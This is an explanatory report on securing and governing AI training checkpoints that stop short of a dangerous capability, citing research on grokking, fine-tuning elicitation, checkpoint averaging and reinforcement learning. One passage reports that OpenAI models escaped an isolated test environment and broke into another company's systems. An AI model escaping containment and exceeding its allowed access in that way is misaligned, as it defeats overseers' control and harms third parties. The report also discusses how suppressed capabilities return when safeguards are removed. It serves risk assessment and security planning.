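# Securing and governing AI checkpoints that stop just short of a dangerous capability

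## What stopping short of a dangerous capability means

The developer of a large AI model saves copies of it at intervals during training. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a file of the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine what the model does. A developer who fears that further training will make the model dangerous, for instance by enabling it to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, can stop. But the last checkpoint remains, and anyone who has the file can continue training it. How much stopping reduces the risk depends on how much work remained to reach the dangerous capability and on who could do that work.

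The difficulty is sharpest with a near-threshold checkpoint, one that tests below a level of ability thought dangerous but may be close to it.

### The stages of training

Training runs in stages, each starting from the weights the previous stage produced. The first stage, pretraining, is usually the largest. The model processes a huge body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models on trillions of tokens this way. Grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of science all help with prediction, so the model learns them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes the other techniques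 of modern AI as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from this one process.

Mid-training continues the same exercise on a smaller and better-chosen body of text, typically heavy in mathematics, code and technical writing.

Everything after that is post-training. It usually opens with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model studies written examples of good answers. This is still next-token prediction. According to PyTorch, which develops a widely used library for training neural networks, the one crucial difference is that the model learns to produce only the answer and takes the prompt as given. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) gives pretraining, fine-tuning and RL as the standard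 order. It distinguishes the stages by their data, since the model imitates a fixed dataset in the first two and learns from text it generates itself in RL.

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) says that pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. The division is rough, because models also learn during post-training, through reinforcement learning (RL). Jared Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, lists solving science problems and writing code among the things models learn through RL in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

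A checkpoint can come from any point in this sequence, and one saved before the planned training ends is an intermediate checkpoint. Running the model requires only the weights. A model with 100 billion parameters (individual weights), stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Developers who want to resume a run also save its place in the data and the optimizer state, a set of running averages that the training program keeps for every weight. In a common setup, this makes the saved files about seven times as large. Someone with only the weights can still train the model further, though training is less stable just after the restart.

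### Compute and loss

Training compute measures how much arithmetic a run has used. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and for text-prediction training a standard approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Each token costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its prediction. It costs about four more when the training program works back through the network to find out how each weight should change. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning all the weights of the same model on 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁹, a hundred-thousandth as much. RL costs more per token than the formula suggests, since the model has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them. Several laws use a model's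 total FLOP to decide whether they cover it.

Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for every token in a test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

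L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token *t* | the tokens before it)

Here T is the number of tokens in the test. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that it gave 0.1 adds 2.30, so a lower L is better. L is also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power L, and a model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

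Loss measures only pretraining. As Kaplan points out, it does not depend on RL, so two models with the same pretraining loss can differ greatly in what they can do for a user.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers the policies of twelve companies. Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, and eight state when the company would halt development.

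A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology when it gives people with only basic relevant training enough help, beyond the tools available in 2021, to create a known biological or chemical threat. In cybersecurity, the common concern is a model that attackers could use to automate or strengthen attacks, for example on critical infrastructure. In automated AI research, the threshold that companies worry about is a model that does research at the level of a human expert and so speeds up AI development. OpenAI also has a "Critical" tier above High, for abilities that pose a meaningful risk of a new kind of severe harm with no ready precedent. A model at that level requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

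These definitions describe what somebody could accomplish with a model. No test measures that directly, so evaluators use stand-ins such as expert questions, simulated break-ins and research tasks. They also need elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or fine-tuning to bring out the most a model can do. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, but only seven of the twelve policies in METR's survey address elicitation.

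### Three ways of stopping short

A developer may cap a training run before it starts by setting a compute budget or a level of loss that the model must not pass. Pachocki wants laboratories to adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reached a particular milestone. The safety margin is the gap between such a cap and the level thought to be dangerous.

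A model whose training is capped has still learned from everything in its training data, including any virology papers and exploit code. The cap removes none of that knowledge, but it leaves the model somewhat weaker in every subject than a longer run would have.

A developer may instead halt a run because a test shows that the dangerous capability has begun to appear. This makes the checkpoint more worrying. The data and equipment for the next step are usually ready, and if the optimizer state was saved, the run can resume exactly where it stopped.

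OpenAI halted some of its training in the summer of 2026. Its models had escaped their isolated environment during an internal security test and broken into another company's systems. Separately, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on August 18, reports a two-week pause in RL on the latest models intended for deployment. The company also put its largest planned RL run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the model's behavior and test its safeguards.

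OpenAI's pause in RL training on Astra is an imperfect example of stopping short of a dangerous capability. The pretrained weights already existed, and the pause did not change them. The company also did not know whether Astra was still below the threshold. It wanted time to strengthen its monitoring and containment, and had no plan to keep the model at that level permanently. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that GPT-6 Astra came out in early September. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that a separate 11-day pause ended on October 1. The checkpoints existed throughout both pauses.

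The remaining approach is to complete the training run but exclude or remove particular knowledge. In data filtering, the developer keeps chosen material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In unlearning, the developer trains a finished model further to remove knowledge it already has. Either way, the model still reasons, writes code and follows technical papers at full strength, and those skills could help it learn the missing material.

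The gaps in filtered and unlearned models differ in what the weights contain. A filtered model's weights never encoded the dangerous material, except for what the model can work out from related subjects. An unlearned model's weights once encoded it, and the extra training may have erased it or only blocked access to it.

### Absent, latent and suppressed capabilities

A model that fails a test for a dangerous ability may be in any of three conditions, which can't be distinguished by the score alone.

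The capability is absent if the weights lack what it requires and only substantial further learning could supply it. It is latent if the model does not show it when tested unmodified but gains it after little further training. It is suppressed if the model already has it but something prevents its use, such as training to refuse, an output filter, or unlearning that hid the knowledge without erasing it. A well-chosen prompt or the removal of a safeguard can bring back a suppressed capability without any change to the weights. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes growing evidence that leading models can plan and carry out attacks, "especially when safeguards are lowered".

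A model that has only been pretrained has many latent capabilities. It continues text, so a person who asks it for advice may get more questions similar to their own. Fine-tuning on example conversations turns it into an assistant that answers, largely with knowledge it already had.

OpenAI's pretraining loss data suggest how much later training can add. The base models (models that have only been pretrained) for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same on held-out code, despite being almost three years apart. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which learn through RL to work through a problem before answering. If he is right, a limit on loss set just beyond GPT-4's level would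 have allowed nearly all of that progress.

It does not follow that everything GPT-5.2 could do was already latent in GPT-4. The two products had different base models, and post-training grew in those years into a large effort, well beyond "little further training". The comparison is also somewhat uncertain, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer after GPT-4, which may have shifted the scores, and because the held-out sample is small, as OpenAI acknowledges. Pretraining loss began to fall quickly again with GPT-5.3.

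### Completion cost

A latent capability differs from an absent one only in degree, so a developer needs to know how much compute, data, skill and time it would take to train a checkpoint past the threshold. These requirements determine who could finish the training and how soon.

The compute needed to cross a threshold from the checkpoint can vary widely. If the model with 100 billion parameters needs only 100 million well-chosen tokens, the compute formula gives 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is trivial next to the original run. Stopping short then gives little protection against anyone who has the weights and the right data. If the model needs another trillion tokens, it takes ten thousand times as much compute, which far fewer people could afford. But compute may not be the obstacle. The original developer has the training data, the RL tasks with their graders, and staff who have done it before,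 while a thief may have only the weights. If the developer publishes the weights, everyone who downloads them starts from roughly the thief's position, but there may be thousands of them and they can share what they learn.

Crossing a capability threshold is also different from causing harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), pictures the distance as a ladder leading up to a gate, the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. The rungs are the actor's expertise, money, materials and access, and a model may supply some of those that are missing. In one study CSIS cites, nonexperts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants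 found that models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed the multistage work itself. Those models are now well over a year old, so the result is weak reassurance about current ones. Cyberattacks have fewer physical requirements because whole operations take place online, so a model completed at low cost would bring an attacker much closer to being able to cause harm.

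Four decision-makers need an estimate of what it would take to complete the dangerous capability. The developer uses it to choose where to stop. A regulator needs it to write compute rules, since a model under a limit today may exceed that limit after someone else fine-tunes it. The security lead needs it to decide how heavily to guard a file that looks harmless on tests. Whoever decides whether to publish the weights has the least room for error, because nobody can recall a file that others have already downloaded.

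## Finding out what a stopped model has already learned

Test scores alone can't show how much of a capability a checkpoint's weights already hold. Researchers have studied this by examining the internals of small networks, by fine-tuning checkpoints from different points in a run, and by comparing runs that stop abruptly with runs that end normally.

### Progress before the score moves

The clearest case comes from networks far too small to be useful. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a network of about 400,000 parameters on division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 97 as hours wrap around at 12 on a clock. They trained it on half of all the possible equations and tested it on the other half. Within 1,000 steps it got nearly all the training equations right, evidently from memory. It got almost none of the test equations right for the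 first 100,000 steps, and it took close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. The researchers named this late jump in test accuracy grokking.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside a network during the wait. Theirs had a single layer and learned to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113, from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The finished network adds by rotation:

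1. It turns each number into a position on a circle by computing the sine and cosine of w × a and of w × b. The frequency w equals 2πk/113 for some whole number k.
2. It adds the two angles with the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching identity for the sine.
3. It scores every candidate answer c, from 0 to 112, by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

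With a single frequency, some wrong answer always scores within 0.2% of the right one. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies, because only the right answer scores highest on all five. Performance fell to chance when the researchers deleted these five frequencies, and improved slightly when they deleted the other 95% of frequencies.

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the mechanism, they could go back and measure how much of it was present at each point in the training run. Their "restricted loss" is the network's loss when its output is limited to the five key frequencies, and it falls as the rotation method develops. Their "excluded loss" is the loss on the training examples with those frequencies removed, and it rises as the network stops relying on memorized answers.

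For the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training examples), the network only memorized. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Test loss dropped suddenly only after epoch 9,400, as training removed the memorized answers, which took until about epoch 14,000. A developer who stopped this run at epoch 9,400 would have had a network that failed its test even though it already contained a method for passing it.

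This shows that a model can build most of a capability while its test score stays flat, but it gives developers of large models little they can use. Nanda and colleagues identified the five frequencies from the finished network, so nobody could have computed either measure in time to decide whether to stop. They also had no way to predict when the test score would jump.

The measures also carry over poorly to other networks, even on closely related tasks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier findings that a change in training settings can produce a different mechanism for the same addition task. Multiplication modulo a prime looked disorderly when researchers analyzed it with the tool that works for addition, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a different mathematical transform makes the pattern clear. If the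 right measure changes between addition and multiplication, a measure of whether a model can plan a cyberattack is a long way off.

The training was also unusual in that the network processed the same few thousand examples thousands of times, whereas a large language model processes most of its text about once. When Nanda and colleagues used enough training data, the delay between learning the training examples and passing the test disappeared.

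### Delayed learning in language models

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for the same delay in OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They took ten pretraining checkpoints and recorded when the loss on each sampled training text settled at a low value. They then lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge. Benchmark scores typically began to climb steadily some time after the loss on related training text had settled. The delay was longer for harder material and varied by subject, so the model did not start improving on everything at the same time.

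OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer sends each token to a few of its many small subnetworks. Li and colleagues found that the routes for different texts became more alike during the delay, and that these routing patterns correlated strongly with benchmark scores after fine-tuning. A developer could compute these patterns during a run with almost no extra computation. However, any two quantities that change steadily over a run will correlate, and the study used only ten checkpoints of one model. The researchers also grouped test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, which alone makes each group's score appear to jump at that point.

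Smaller experiments support the same conclusion. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) follows models of 35 to 130 million parameters as they learn five points of English grammar. The models became accurate first on sentences whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text, and only later on sentences with unfamiliar phrases.

One well-known jump in ability comes very early in training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an analysis of 34 models by Olsson and colleagues. Every model with more than one layer abruptly became better at using earlier text in the prompt, between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. A current run of 25 trillion tokens passes that point in its first 0.02%, so a near-threshold checkpoint will already have this ability. Delayed learning in language models is therefore probably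 real, but none of these studies provides an internal measure of a particular dangerous skill.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

A model's progress can be hidden simply because the success rates of individual steps multiply. Suppose a simulated break-in takes 30 steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and one error ruins the attempt. The chance of success is p³⁰, which is 4% at p = 0.90 and 40% at p = 0.97. An improvement of seven percentage points on each step therefore raises success on the whole task almost tenfold.

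Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around and ask how long a task a model can complete with a given probability of success, s. The answer is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Success on 30 steps | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4% | 7 steps |
| 0.97 | 40% | 23 steps |
| 0.99 | 74% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 97% | 693 steps |

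A checkpoint with 90% accuracy per step would probably fail ten out of ten attempts at the 30-step task, and an evaluator might reasonably conclude that it was far from the threshold. Scoring the individual steps would better show how close it is. The arithmetic doesn't show how much training it takes to go from 90% to 97%, which may be a great deal.

The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs. Per-turn accuracy fell as the task went on.

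Part of the reason was the models' own mistakes. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, later accuracy fell further, and larger models were no less affected. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not manage four steps in a single turn, while its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100. Later training can change both accuracy per step and the way errors build up, so a forecast from the formula could be too low as well as too high. An agent that notices and repairs its errors will also do better than the formula predicts.

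### Whether sudden jumps are real

The same arithmetic underlies an older dispute about whether large models acquire abilities suddenly. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, where models perform at chance until they reach a certain size and then do much better. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness might come from how the abilities were scored. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts their finding that all-or-nothing scores such as exact match jumped sharply while the underlying probabilities improved smoothly.

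*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form of the argument. Let Z be a model's underlying score on a task and τ the pass mark. A pass-or-fail test reports only

A = P(Z > τ)

and A can shoot up while Z improves gradually. A claim of a real jump is stronger, on this account, if it survives a change of metric, of prompt and of the subset of questions, and if somebody can trace it to a mechanism inside the model. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) records another explanation, that larger models are simply better at using the examples in a prompt and at following instructions, and that this shows up as a jump on many tests at once.

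*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* cites evidence that some jumps in capability persist even when performance is scored with continuous measures. It also describes models that stay at chance on a hard task until their pretraining loss falls below a particular value, then improve steadily. Such a threshold would help anyone who wants to cap training by loss, but only if the value for a dangerous task were known before a model crossed it.

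More recent work suggests that both sides were looking at too few training runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition using hundreds of random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. They then tested the models on longer sums than those in the training data. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, those that had learned to handle longer sums and those that had not. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew. Anyone who trained one model at each size could have seen either a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous loss.

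Hundreds of full training runs of a large language model would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated them. They made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, gave each copy new random weights in its last attention layer and its output layer, and trained it on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored close to zero. At 10% the copies split into two groups, and above 20% they all scored around or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. Most of the jump came from copies learning to answer in the required format.

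A score of zero may mean only that the model does not yet produce answers the grader accepts. A single smaller run that never acquired an ability is weak evidence that the next run won't, since another seed might have given a different result. It is unknown how much frontier models vary by seed, because nobody trains them hundreds of times.

### What fine-tuning brings out

A more direct way to find hidden progress is to train a checkpoint a little further and test it again. Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, did this with eight checkpoints from across the pretraining run of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on several tasks, with at most 6,000 examples per task, and compared the scores before and after.

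The tasks fell into two groups. On some, the model improved during pretraining and fine-tuning added almost nothing. On others, it never improved, however long pretraining went on. One of these was MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The final pretrained model scored 0.327 on it, about what guessing gives, and 0.792 after fine-tuning.

The interesting tasks are the ones that pretraining never appeared to teach. The table shows how much fine-tuning raised the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

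| Pretraining step | Gain from fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.062 |
| 18,000 | 0.149 |
| 342,000 | 0.286 |
| 424,000 | 0.297 |
| 505,000 | 0.304 |
| 738,000 | 0.264 |

Scores before fine-tuning stayed flat throughout the run, but something in the weights had changed, since the same fine-tuning produced more than four times the gain at step 342,000 as at step 1,000. The gain stopped growing after roughly step 424,000, with about two-fifths of the run still to go. Fine-tuning a model stopped at that point would therefore have worked almost as well on these tasks as fine-tuning the finished model.

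The result has two possible explanations, and the experiment can't separate them. Pretraining may have taught the model the tasks in a form it couldn't express, or it may have made the model faster at learning tasks it still didn't know. The difference matters little for estimating how much work it would take to complete the model, because the later checkpoint needs less work in both cases. A bigger concern is whether the result applies more widely. Sun and Dredze had the computing power to follow only one small model, and their tasks were exercises such as summarizing news and comparing sentences, which are very different from virology or hacking. Snell and colleagues have since used the same kind of fine-tuning to predict when a jump in capability will come.

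*Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to favor the first explanation, at least in simple cases. The researchers trained a small model to count how often a chosen letter, mostly *a*, occurs in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count *b*, using strings that always had exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one, and it largely did. It seemed to have lost the ability to count *a*, but the ability came back when the researchers removed 5 to 15 neurons. A linear classifier could also recover the number of *a*'s from the model's internal activations.

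Jain and colleagues call such a small, localized change a wrapper, because it covers an existing ability without replacing it. The effect was strongest at the low learning rates usual in fine-tuning. Higher rates sometimes altered the underlying ability too.

The researchers repeated the test on models that write short children's stories. They trained the models to write plot twists, fine-tuned them not to, and then trained them to write twists again. They gave the same final training to a comparison model whose pretraining data had contained no twists. Before this final training, the share of stories with a twist had fallen to 12% in two of the six fine-tuned models, the same share as in the comparison model. After 300 steps, those two had reached 69% and 81%, while the comparison model had reached 44%. After 3,000 steps, the comparison model had caught up, at 81%.

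Nearly all of these percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from a small sample of stories, so the exact gaps mean little. The loss curves are stronger evidence. Within 30 to 300 steps, the fine-tuned models' loss fell to a level that the comparison model never reached.

Given the wrapper finding, an ability that safety training has suppressed in a near-threshold checkpoint may be almost intact. Likewise, when a little fine-tuning gives the checkpoint an impressive new ability, much of that ability was probably there already. The finding can't be assumed to apply to all later training, because Jain and colleagues chose tasks for which pretraining had already supplied a relevant skill, and large-scale reinforcement learning may add much more than a wrapper.

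### Runs that stop before the learning rate falls

Some of a stopped model's ability can be hidden simply because training ended before the learning rate came down. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers commonly raise it at the start, hold it high for most of the run and lower it toward the end. While the rate is high, the weights keep bouncing around a good solution, and test scores vary from one checkpoint to the next. Lowering it lets the weights settle. If a run stops before then, its last checkpoint tests worse than it would after a short period of further training with the rate lowered as usual.

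Averaging the weights of several recent checkpoints has a similar effect and requires no training. Suppose a developer has saved three checkpoints. The first has weights θ, the second θ − g₁ and the third θ − g₁ − g₂, where g₁ and g₂ are the changes made between saves. Their average is

θ − ⅔g₁ − ⅓g₂

The later change counts for less, as it would have if the learning rate had been falling. *WSM* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to weight the checkpoints in such an average to imitate any steadily falling schedule. The imitation is approximate, because the model would have followed a slightly different path if the learning rate had actually fallen.

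The most useful measurements come from NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on a model with 120 billion parameters. NVIDIA held the learning rate constant for most of the first 20 trillion tokens and lowered it over the last 5 trillion. During the constant phase, it averaged checkpoints from the preceding 125, 250 or 500 billion tokens. The best of the three averages beat the latest single checkpoint by 2 to 4 points across 12 benchmarks, though choosing the best of three somewhat overstates the benefit of averaging. The advantage shrank as the learning rate fell, and by the end the two were about equal.

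Averaging checkpoints can even replace the decay. Tian and colleagues took a checkpoint that had seen 10.2 trillion tokens and trained two copies of it on another 400 billion. One copy had a falling learning rate and a mean score of 62.7 on their benchmarks. The other kept a constant rate, and the average of its last checkpoints scored 64.0. Both copies did this extra training, about 4% of the original run, on carefully selected text, so the 1.3-point difference is the advantage of averaging over decay, not the gain from averaging a run that had simply stopped. NVIDIA found a similar advantage over short decays on a smaller model, but none when it used averaging to imitate decays of a trillion tokens or more.

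A gain of a few points on ordinary benchmarks might matter on a long task. If averaging checkpoints raised accuracy per step from 0.90 to 0.93, success on the 30-step task would rise from 4% to 11%. No measurement shows that the gain carries over in this way, but an evaluator can check with little effort by testing an average of recent checkpoints alongside the last one. Anyone who obtains several checkpoints can make the same average.

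Skipping the decay also affects how well a model responds to later training. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pretrained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with and without a final decay, then fine-tuned them all on the same data. The 8-billion-parameter model without decay scored 0.8 points below the best model with decay before fine-tuning, and 1.1 points above the best one afterward. The ranking also reversed at 1 billion parameters. According to the researchers, this happens because a model trained without decay ends in a flatter region of the loss, where further changes to the weights do less damage to what it has learned.

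The difference of about a point is small, and the tests covered general knowledge, truthfulness and following instructions. But the result is awkward for a developer who stops a run early. The undecayed 8-billion-parameter model was the better starting point for fine-tuning, even though its pretraining loss was 0.127 higher than the best decayed model's, which corresponds to about 14% more perplexity. Under a cap on loss, it would have looked like the safer model to keep.

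## Estimating what later training can add

Some of the largest gains from later training have cost about $20 in computing, while others took tens of thousands of GPU hours. The same fine-tuning can also greatly improve one checkpoint and do almost nothing for another. An estimate for a stopped model therefore has to account for what the checkpoint has already learned as well as the training somebody might add.

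### A thousand worked examples

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 difficult questions with step-by-step solutions from one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, NVIDIA's data-center chips, or about seven GPU hours. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, the model went from 8 correct answers out of 30 to 15, and to 17 when the researchers also made it reason for longer. Its score on MATH-500, 500 competition problems, rose from 84% to 93%. Training on the full pool of 59,000 questions, from which the researchers had picked the 1,000, took 394 GPU hours and gave about the same result.

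Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, fine-tuned the same model on 817 examples and reached 57% on the AIME and 95% on MATH-500. With the same method, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size with weaker pretraining, reached only about 10% on the AIME. The examples apparently taught the newer model to use mathematics it had already learned in pretraining, and the older model had learned less.

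The seven GPU hours don't include most of what made these gains possible. Alibaba had pretrained the model on 18 trillion tokens and then post-trained it, and stronger models had written many of the solutions. Someone who wanted to finish a near-threshold checkpoint this way would need similar examples of the dangerous task. They couldn't use this method if no stronger model or human expert could supply those examples.

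More recent work also finds that the quality of examples matters more than their number, but it uses far more than a thousand. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes an open model with 7.4 billion parameters, trained from scratch by two Chinese institutes. When its developers discarded about half of a pool of fine-tuning examples, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 67.8 to 68.8. The version they released was still trained on 4.9 million examples, and it scores 97% on MATH-500.

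### The same fine-tuning on different checkpoints

*ZGCM-1* also reports a test close to what an evaluator of a stopped model would want. It compares checkpoints from successive points in training after giving each a short round of fine-tuning on the same examples. The checkpoint from the end of general pretraining, after 4.2 trillion tokens, scored 36% on MATH-500 once fine-tuned. The one from the end of mid-training, which added 600 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and worked reasoning, scored 74%, so the short fine-tuning alone clearly did not supply the ability.

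The comparison is a little uneven because the last checkpoint had three passes through the fine-tuning examples and the others had two. The fine-tuning may also have brought out less than the earlier checkpoint could do. That checkpoint scored 44% after fine-tuning on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but the last few checkpoints of general pretraining averaged almost 60% when the developers tested them directly on a subset of the questions. Some of the apparent gain from mid-training could therefore be ability the model already had, though that is unlikely to account for a doubling in mathematics.

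Adding the missing ability was affordable, at least for a model this small. By the compute formula, the mid-training took about 2.7 × 10²² FLOP. At the speed the developers report for their main training run, that is roughly 13,000 H100 hours, or $30,000 to $40,000 at $2.50 to $3 an hour. The real cost may have been about double, because the later stages used very long texts, which train less efficiently. Preparing the data was probably harder. The developers filtered a pool of 2.86 trillion tokens and had other models reconstruct about 200,000 reasoning examples. They have published the result, so anyone can now skip that work for mathematics, but somebody would have to repeat it for a dangerous subject.

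Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled version of this comparison in *EvoLM*. They trained more than 100 models of 1 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, varying one stage at a time. A 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 160 billion tokens of general educational text solved 6% of a set of grade-school word problems after fine-tuning on 100,000 mathematics examples. With another 50 billion tokens of pretraining before the fine-tuning, mostly mathematics, it solved 21%. Without the extra pretraining, fine-tuning helped little, even with a hundred times as many examples as s1 used.

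Additional general pretraining can have the same effect. Two 4-billion-parameter models had the same mathematics pretraining and the same fine-tuning, but the one pretrained on 80 billion tokens averaged 11% on mathematics after fine-tuning, and the one pretrained on 160 billion averaged 22%. Returns diminished later, and the 1-billion-parameter models gained little beyond 80 billion tokens. A small amount of fine-tuning may therefore fall well short of making an early pretraining checkpoint dangerous, but a checkpoint from near the end is little safer than the finished model. Most near-threshold checkpoints at large companies will be late ones, because dangerous abilities tend to appear late in training, often during RL.

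### The dispute over what reinforcement learning adds

If RL only makes a model more reliable at things it can already do, a careful evaluator can find out in advance what RL would add, but if RL creates new abilities, no test of the stopped checkpoint will reveal them all.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, argue for the first view. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. For a model that succeeds with probability p each time,

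pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.01, a single attempt almost always fails, but at least one of 256 attempts succeeds 92% of the time. Models trained with RL did better than their base models on one attempt, but with hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and often overtook them. This suggests that RL concentrated the models on solutions they could already find and dropped some of the rarer ones. Qi and colleagues saw the same pattern as they prolonged RL. The share of correct answers on solvable problems kept rising, but after four passes through the data the models solved fewer problems within 16 attempts.

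How much the reliability added by RL matters in a field depends on how quickly attempts can be checked. An attacker who tries to break into a test copy of a system can see which attempt worked, so an ability that appears once in 256 attempts may be usable without further training. Someone with 256 candidate laboratory protocols has no such quick check, so the added reliability would make much more difference.

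When k is large, a model can also pass by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random has about a 64% chance of answering a question correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts. An evaluator using pass@k to look for hidden ability needs to read some of the successful attempts.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA replied in *ProRL* that most RL experiments had been too short. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, and took measures to stop it from settling on a few approaches. The original model failed some of the puzzles on every attempt, while the trained model regularly solved them. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest. On some mathematics problems, where the original model was already strong, pass@k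 at high k stayed flat or fell, as Yue and colleagues would predict.

If a stopped checkpoint fails a task hundreds of times, RL might still teach it the task, though the failures suggest that doing so would take more resources. *ProRL* used about 16,000 GPU hours on a very small model, and its training tasks came with automatic graders.

A third result complicates both positions. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using RL with different kinds of rewards. Its MATH-500 score rose by 29 points when they rewarded correct answers, 24 when they rewarded wrong answers, and 21 when they gave rewards at random. Random and wrong-answer rewards did little or nothing for Llama and OLMo models. The Qwen model often wrote short programs as part of its reasoning, which correlated with correct answers, and almost any RL made it do this more often.

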